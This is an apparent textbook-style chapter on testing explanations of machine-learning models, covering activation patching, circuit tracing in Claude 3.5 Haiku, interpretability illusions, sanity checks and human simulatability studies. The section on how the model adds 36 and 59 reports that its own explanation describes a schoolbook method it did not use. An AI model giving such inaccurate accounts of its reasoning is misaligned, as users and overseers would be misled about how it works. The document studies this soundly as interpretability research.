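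Some changes are impossible for the applicant to make. The 24-year-old is 3 points short only because the model subtracts 5 points from anyone under 25, so she would get the loan if she were a year older. This is useless as advice, because all she can do is wait. Developers can exclude such changes from $P$. If the method measures changes in pounds, it will then produce the explanation that she would get the loan if she saved £3,000 more. But this would hide the age rule, so an explanation meant to help her challenge the refusal should use a set of changes that includes age.

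A counterfactual explanation can also describe the model correctly but be wrong about what would happen if a person acted on it. The standard form assumes that all the other variables stay the same, but changing one thing in a person's life can change others. If the bank's model also gave points for time in the current job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid job would gain points for income but lose points for time in the job.

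### Intervening inside the network

The changes so far have all been to inputs, and they can't show which steps a model took. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the person who receives it forms a picture of the model that further observations don't contradict. They deliberately leave out correctness because nobody can fully verify it. However, the two earlier accounts of how the bank's model reaches its total both pass this test if people observe only the model's outputs, even though the accounts are incompatible.

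Researchers can separate such accounts by changing an internal state, a method often called activation patching. It goes like this:

1. Run the model on one input and record its internal states.
2. Run it on a second input, and record these too.
3. Run it on the first input again, but at one chosen place replace the internal state with the one from the second run.
4. Let the rest of the calculation continue, and compare the new output with what each explanation predicts.

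The 40-year-old has 3 points for income and 4 for savings, and a second applicant has 5 for income and 1 for savings. Their totals are 10 and 11. We copy the model's intermediate result from the second applicant's run into the first's.

| Account of the model | Intermediate result, first applicant | Intermediate result, second applicant | First applicant's total after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles income, then adds savings | 6 | 10 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
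| Adds income and savings, then income again | 7 | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The accounts give the same predictions for every applicant but predict different results for this experiment. If the total is 14, the intermediate result held the doubled income.

A language model doesn't have one convenient intermediate result, so researchers first have to find the states worth changing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, using the more readable replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues describe. For a given prompt, the method diagrams which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The team treats the diagram as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the original model.

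In one case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The diagram showed both routes, the first running through Texas features. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that make the model name a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.

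In the most convincing test, the team ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who explained the original answer only by a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have expected this. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the team had to switch on their features more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the process.

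Interventions can also show when something happens. The model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The team suppressed these features and switched on one for "green" at different places in the text, but this changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of its plans.

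### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the same study, the model's own explanation of one answer doesn't match the one researchers traced. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got this, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Lindsey and colleagues had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each of its features was active. They found that the model uses parallel paths to add.

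One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate features for a sum of about 92. Another path finds the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The team compares this to looking up an entry in a table, because the model seems to have memorised which last digits produce which last digit in the sum. Later features combine the two results.

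This is enough to give the right answer. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the correct one. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

| | School method | Traced paths |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Rest of the answer | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | About 36 plus about 60 is about 92 |
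| Does the rest depend on adding 6 and 9? | Yes, through the carried 1 | No |

The two accounts predict the same answer to every sum, as long as the estimate is good enough, but they predict different results if someone interferes with the addition of 6 and 9. If the model used the school method, it would also lose the carried 1, and 3 + 5 would give 8 for the first digit. If the traced account is right, the last digit should be wrong but the estimate of about 92 should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. This disrupted the features for the last digit but had relatively little effect on the estimate, as the traced account predicts.

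The team found that the model used the same parallel paths in the conversation as it did for a bare sum, not the school method, because the same features were behind the "95" it gave before explaining itself. They think the explanation doesn't match the method because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. The explanation is a good description of how a person could check the answer, but a false account of how the model got it.

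The traced account is also incomplete. The replacement features reproduce the original model's activity imperfectly, and the diagrams fill the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the 36 at the right point. The team also removes the less important features from each diagram and groups the rest by hand. They say that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successes capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two paths exist and affect the answer, but not that they are all there is to the addition.

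Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and newer ones may add differently. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out $3^2-2$ while copying a sentence. This suggests that newer models also calculate without writing down the steps, but the experiment did not trace how they add.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce exactly the expected output even though the explanation behind it is false. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this for a refined kind of patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A layer's activity usually carries information about many things at once, so researchers often replace only the activity along one direction (a fixed combination of units).

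A tiny network shows the problem. It takes in a number $x$ and has three internal units. Unit 1 holds $x$, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 is always zero, although the output would respond to it if it ever changed. Unit 3 holds $x$ and does all the work. The output is

$$0\times\text{unit 1}+2\times\text{unit 2}+1\times\text{unit 3},$$

which is always $x$. Now suppose a researcher believes that the network stores $x$ in an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. She tests this by copying the activity along that direction from a run with 5 into a run with 1. Units 1 and 2 add up to 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch has to add 4, which it splits equally between them.

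| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run with 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal run with 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run with 1 after patching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as she predicted. But units 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the output in a normal run. The patch worked because it activated unit 2, which is otherwise inactive. Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in real language models, in tasks that involved working out which person a sentence refers to and recalling facts. They don't think researchers should give up patching directions, and they describe a case where it found the right place, although earlier work on the network had already indicated where to look.

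In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also think the illusions in real language models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The reply makes it less clear how common the problem is, but the patch to the tiny network still gives the right output by the wrong route, whatever we call it. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later studied the problem with Grant and colleagues in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). They found that common interventions often push a network's activity outside its normal range. They consider this harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but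 "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally dormant, as the patch does with unit 2.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their tests. Their technique holds the activity in earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the effects they observe there are bound to agree with the diagram. In later layers, a chain of influence in the diagram may not exist in the original model. They therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. This is sensible but not conclusive, since the researcher with the tiny network also got the answer she expected.

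She could have discovered her mistake by looking at unit 2, which had always been zero in normal runs. The same check raises some doubt about the addition case, because Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which the model probably doesn't do by itself. The swap of Texas for California is somewhat safer, since the California features came from a run in which the model was using them.

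## Whether rival explanations fit equally well

The researcher who patched the tiny network got the output she had predicted. But someone who knew that unit 3 alone determined the output could have calculated the same result from the weights, so the result was no reason to prefer her explanation. A successful prediction supports an explanation only if its rivals would have led us to expect a different result. If an explanation would have fitted equally well had the model worked differently, we can't learn from it how the model works.

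The difference has to concern something the explanation is about. "It relies on pale backgrounds" could still be true of the husky classifier if someone retrained it from other random weights, but should stop being true if they retrained it on photographs in which huskies stand in snow as often as wolves do.

### Hardness to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch similarly argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. His main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter drives the warmth to the other side of the world. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis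 is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. This implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody could adjust it to fit a world in which they didn't.

Some explanations of models are as easy to vary as the myth. The explanation "The application resembled those of people who did not repay" would fit almost any refusal by almost any lending model.

Deutsch does not give a way to measure hardness to vary, but with a machine-learning model there are at least two. A researcher can change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Or she can leave the model alone and count how many rival explanations fit it. If she considers $n$ explanations and $m$ of them fit equally well, the evidence has narrowed the choice by

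$$\log_2\frac{n}{m}\ \text{bits}.$$

For example, if she considers 64 regions of a photograph that the husky classifier might rely on, and only two fit its behaviour, this is $\log_2 32=5$ bits. If all 64 fit, it is zero. As with surprise accounting, the number depends on a choice people can dispute, here which explanations to list.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An easy way to change a model is to destroy what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to test saliency maps, which are feature attributions that mark the important pixels in a picture. Their image classifiers are now old, but later researchers have copied their experimental design.

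"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" made a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and made a new map at each stage. In another test, it trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until the network got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network can only memorise, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

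The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps changed a lot in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative influences while tracing the score back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers were random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. People could still make out a bird in its map after several blocks of layers had become random, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

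Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A map that neatly outlines a bird may show only that there is a bird in the picture, even though it convinces people because they recognise birds by their outlines.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map has little else to highlight, so it may resemble the map of a random network. The paper describes tests with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. Maps from Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and differed from a random network's, so the method passed. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make maps of single-object pictures more informative.

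In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on the labels that language models write for features. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct one layer's activity from a few active units. In most of these experiments, the autoencoder had 64 units for every number in the layer's activity, but could use only 32 at a time. A language model read texts that activated a unit and described what they had in common. To score the description, the team marked words in other texts and had the language model use the description to judge which marked words activated the unit.

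The team did this for several models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and for copies with random weights. For the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored worse. When the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the descriptions scored close to chance.

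A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature is something the network learned. The descriptions of random networks may well be true, because even a random network can respond consistently to the same word. Heap and colleagues found that most features in every layer of random networks responded to one or a few particular words, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words. The scores had missed this difference. Even an accurate description such as "responds to the word 'loan'" is weak evidence that anyone has found out what a network learned.

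*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

The paper's proposal is to treat explanations as statistical hypotheses. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and to $B$ random copies of it, and counts the copies, $k$, for which the resulting explanation fits at least as well. Then

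$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If 7 out of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, $p=8/101\approx0.08$, which most scientists would consider too high to rule out chance. Using 20 copies can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then $1/21\approx0.048$.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's activity. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance in every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies in any layer. Any network receives words like "awful" as input, so a probe can detect their meaning whether or not the network does anything with it. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the trained network beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations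 of places did better. The names alone predicted latitude and longitude fairly well, but the trained version of a small Pythia model was clearly ahead of the random ones by the last layers.

Beating random copies is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Passing shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations could all pass.

### Attribution methods that disagree

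Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

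The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One of their measures is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. This measure can overstate how much the methods agree. For example, one network predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, and the team compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so two methods could not score below 60%.

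Other measures showed more disagreement. In rankings of all seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for several defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

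Some of these methods measure different things, so they aren't really rivals. Suppose an applicant to the bank has 1 point for income and 4 for savings, so the model gives her $2\times1+4=6$. One more point for income would add 2 to her total, and one more for savings would add 1, so the gradient ranks income first. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input. It attributes 2 of her 6 points to income and 4 to savings, so it ranks savings first. Both methods are right about the model. Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods in their data.

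Someone who reads only that savings were "the most important factor" can't tell which question the method answered. In a separate study, the team showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

### Many circuits in one small network

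In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network can settle such disputes. They used networks so small that they could check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

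The team searched in two directions. First, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remaining piece, or circuit, that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of its units. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second search, they started from just two candidate algorithms and used patching to test where in the network the steps of each might be. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to locate them in the network. The two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible because they involve different steps or put the same steps in different places.

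The problem got worse as the networks grew. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so tiny networks with one trivial task may exaggerate the problem. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

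Many of these circuits pass because deletion tests only whether a circuit could produce the output alone, not whether the network normally relies on it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The explanations that the network uses A, that it uses B, and that it uses both all pass the deletion test. Keeping only the smallest circuits leaves A and B, with no reason to prefer either. We can separate all three explanations by keeping the input at 0 and setting each unit to 1 in turn.

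| | Output when we set A to 1 | Output when we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 1 | 1 |
| The network | 1 | 1 |

This worked because we knew which units to change. In a large network, a backup component may take over only in certain contexts, and researchers often don't know where to look for it.

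Some different circuits may not be rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components of a language model overlapped heavily between tasks. Removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, so the model needs them. But listing them can't explain how the model does a particular task, since nearly the same list would fit another task. Circuits of single neurons were specific to a task, but they varied too much from one example to the next to describe the task as a whole.

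### Matching an algorithm to any network

Testing an algorithm against a network also requires choosing how to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's steps, and too loose a translation can make a false explanation seem to fit. In the earlier example, patching showed that the bank's model doubles the 40-year-old's income points and then adds her savings points. Suppose one layer of the model holds 6 for the doubled income and 4 for the savings. Someone who believes that the model starts by adding income and savings can halve the 6, add the 4, and claim that the layer contains the sum, 7.

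Her account even passes a patching test. The second applicant's sum is 6, so she has to change the layer so that half the first number plus the second equals 6, without changing the income. The first number stays at 6 and the second becomes 3. The model then outputs $6+3=9$, as her account predicts. The account fails only if we require each step to correspond to a single number in the layer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the translation can be any reversible function of each layer's activity, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, under these assumptions:

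1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital pictures.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers usually test, which copy in values that the algorithm or network could reach from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks lose information or can't produce every output, but they think its assumptions are reasonable in practice.

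The proof works roughly because a layer that preserves the whole input contains everything needed to calculate what the algorithm would be doing at that point. A flexible enough translation can do this calculation and map the result to whatever activity makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the translation contains the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

The team also tried this on Pythia models, using sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. When another neural network did the translating, the algorithm matched the model in 100% of the tests, even when the model had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear translations, which can only add up fixed multiples of the numbers in a layer, came close to a perfect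 match only for a fully trained model.

The match failed when the team tested it on names that were not in the translation's training data. So one sensible precaution is to require a translation to work on new kinds of cases. Sutter and colleagues agree that this should matter, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

Most researchers allow only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends this restriction, noting that nobody had found a step that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. Even if they are wrong, a linear translation can make a false explanation fit. Halving one number and adding another was enough to do this for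 the false account of the bank's model.

### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have published several seemingly rival accounts of how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and together give the right answer the most support. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that models use trigonometry. They found that models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, a little like the hands of a clock. Lindsey and colleagues traced parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit.

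These accounts are partly compatible. On a dial with ten marks, 6 is six tenths of a turn and 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. A neuron that responds to one position on this dial would respond to all numbers with the same last digit, so it would look like one of the heuristics. The path that finds the last digit of 36 + 59 could also use such a dial. The trigonometric account would then describe how the model stores numbers, the heuristics would describe what single neurons respond to, and the paths would describe how groups of features work together.

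But the three accounts seem to conflict about whether the model follows a general rule. In one, the model turns a dial, which works for any two digits. Lindsey and colleagues instead compare the last-digit path to looking up an entry in a table, and Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models they studied use a single algorithm. If a model has a separate entry for each pair of digits, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should leave 7 + 8 intact, although both sums are 15. If the model turns a dial, there should be no such entry to disable. Researchers would have to run this experiment on a single model, because each explanation could be right about a different model. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, while the other two accounts come mostly from open models with six to eight billion parameters.

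### Choosing between the explanations that remain

It may not always matter that several explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. If two explanations of a network agree about every input and every intervention, it makes no practical difference which one people use. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the model.

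This seems right about explanations that agree on everything, but researchers usually know only that two explanations agree on the interventions they have tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the point precisely by scoring an explanation $e$ on a chosen set of questions about the network:

$$L(e)=\text{average over questions } q \text{ of the error in } e\text{'s answer to } q.$$

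The network's explanation is identifiable if only one candidate explanation has the lowest possible score. If some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of such candidates but not increase it. The paper recommends that researchers state which questions they used and report every remaining explanation.

The purpose of an explanation determines how many questions are enough. A bank that only wants to predict refusals can use either account of how its model reaches the total, but an engineer who wants to modify the step that doubles income needs to know whether the model has such a step.

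In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues. They collect these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including Deutsch's, and use them to compare four methods of explaining networks. They conclude that these methods often neglect simplicity, general laws and unification (explaining different things by the same principle).

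Unification should help, because an explanation that also has to fit other behaviour has more chances to fail. If the same kind of dial explained how a model counts hours and months, the trigonometric account of addition would be harder to dismiss as an artefact of one experiment. Applying to more cases can be evidence that an explanation is true, even if Woodward is right that it does not make the explanation deeper.

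Simplicity is a less reliable guide. It did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject a quite different account of a network. Training mostly rewards a network for right answers, so a network with spare units may well do the same thing twice. In the network that copies its input into A and B, the two simplest explanations that pass the deletion test are both wrong because each includes only one of the units.

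## Whether people who have the explanation predict the model better

An explanation can fit a model better than any other and still not help the reader. Researchers can test whether it helps by asking the reader to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. How well someone who has the explanation can make these predictions is called simulatability, which the husky experiment did not measure.

### What a fair test needs

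Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of that input. For example, she might read an explanation of why a classifier labeled a husky in snow a wolf, then predict its label for the same husky on dark grass.

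Either test can easily mislead, and Hase and Bansal designed theirs to avoid four problems:

- People may read the answer off the explanation. LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so a forward test has to use different inputs from the ones explained.
- People learn from examples too. Someone who sees 16 photographs with their labels may spot the pattern unaided, so researchers need to know how well people predict after seeing the examples alone.
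- If a model is usually right, anyone who knows the right answers can predict it well without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore used as many wrong outputs as right ones.
- An explanation that covers only a few cases looks too good if people can skip the others, so participants had to predict every output.

Researchers should also record how confident people are. If $A$ is the accuracy of their predictions and $C$ their average confidence, the explanation's effects are

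$$\Delta A=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}},\qquad \Delta C=C_{\text{with}}-C_{\text{without}}.$$

An explanation with a large $\Delta C$ and a $\Delta A$ near zero has given people a feeling of understanding and little else.

### Tests of older explanation methods

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw explanations from Anchor (a short rule that nearly guarantees the output), Prototype (a similar known case), Decision Boundary (a series of edits that would reverse the output), and a composite of all four. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

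| Method | Rating, incomes | Change in accuracy, incomes (points) | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

Before seeing the explanations, the students correctly predicted about 71% of the income outputs and 63% of the review outputs. LIME's gain on incomes is the only statistically significant change in the table, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, Prototype also had a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The students took each test first without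 explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Students' ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped them predict the model's output. For film reviews, a student who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 was somewhere between 2.9 percentage points less likely and 5.2 percentage points more likely to predict the next output correctly. The range was almost the same for incomes.

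An explanation that looks reasonable may not help people predict the model's output. In one case, the network called a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, and Anchor gave that word alone as the reason. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were different. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited one. The network called the edited review negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all methods predicted this.

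Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every case, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

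People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, although they could have calculated the answer exactly. People who saw the two-feature formula were no more inclined to follow the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

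The team also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overestimated the price. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, and a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the team pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula had probably been too busy with the numbers to notice the bathrooms. Being able to predict a model evidently doesn't ensure that a person will notice its mistakes.

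### Felt and tested understanding together

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether people who read AI explanations show the illusion of explanatory depth, using a procedure adapted from Rozenblit and Keil. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A model made of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default, and SHAP explanations marked in red the facts that raised the estimate and in blue those that lowered it. Participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale at several stages.

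| Stage | 107 online participants | 40 supervised participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants got an average of 2.66 questions right out of eight. Random guessing would have averaged about 1.86, because six questions had five options and two had three. The supervised participants did only slightly better, at 2.85.

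The supervised participants' average rating fell sharply twice, first when they wrote down how the model works and again when they saw the right answers. The online participants' average fell sharply only when they saw the right answers, and it ended up lower than before they had seen any explanation. Attempting the questions did not significantly lower the ratings in either group, which fits the earlier evidence that people need feedback to judge their own understanding. But the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's predictions, because every group saw explanations before answering the questions. People might have beaten chance by studying only the borrowers and the model's predictions.

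### Predicting a language model from what it writes

These experiments are old, and none of them used a language model that explains itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people's predictions of GPT-4, which is now an old model too. Hong and Roth built on a 2024 test by Yanda Chen's team, in which readers used a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to altered versions of the question. That test measured predictions only with the explanation, and Hong and Roth added a stage without it.

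The study used 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and seven altered versions of each. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Without GPT-4's explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |
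| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

It is doubtful whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the model, though they clearly made people feel they understood it better. Confidence rose by more than a point, but accuracy rose by only about 14 correct answers in 700, or 2 percentage points. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth interpret it as a modest improvement, which may be right, but the data are also compatible with no improvement.

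Participants' comments suggest that people tended to predict well when an explanation included a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations included the fact that a school lunch programme serves only eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail could also distract people. An explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs led a participant to predict that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of someone abandoning a correct prediction.

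Language models benefited far more from the explanations than people did. Hong and Roth had two language models make the same kind of predictions about GPT-4 and two other models. On average, explanations improved the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15. Explanations may have raised accuracy partly by encouraging the predictors to answer more often, since they could apparently decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

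Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers, who are slow and expensive to test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this practice and warns in its subtitle that such readers "can bypass explanations". A language model may already be good at predicting another one trained on similar text, in which case its correct predictions are weak evidence about the explanation. The encouraging results for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also came from tests with language models as readers, so they may not hold for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also mentions work from 2025 that extended these tests to longer answers. Explanations in that work helped more with tasks that require a skill than with tasks that require knowledge.

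### Why an explanation alone cannot reveal mistakes

Many people who ask for an explanation mainly want to know whether the output is right. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate this from predicting the model. For an input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the right answer and $g(x)$ the model's output, and let

$$z(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

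A person may understand the task ($f$), the model ($g$) or the model's errors ($z$). Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation can improve her grasp of the model. But once she has seen the output, an explanation can't improve her grasp of the task or of the errors unless she already has some relevant knowledge or intuitions. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute an explanation from the model and the input, without using the right answer.
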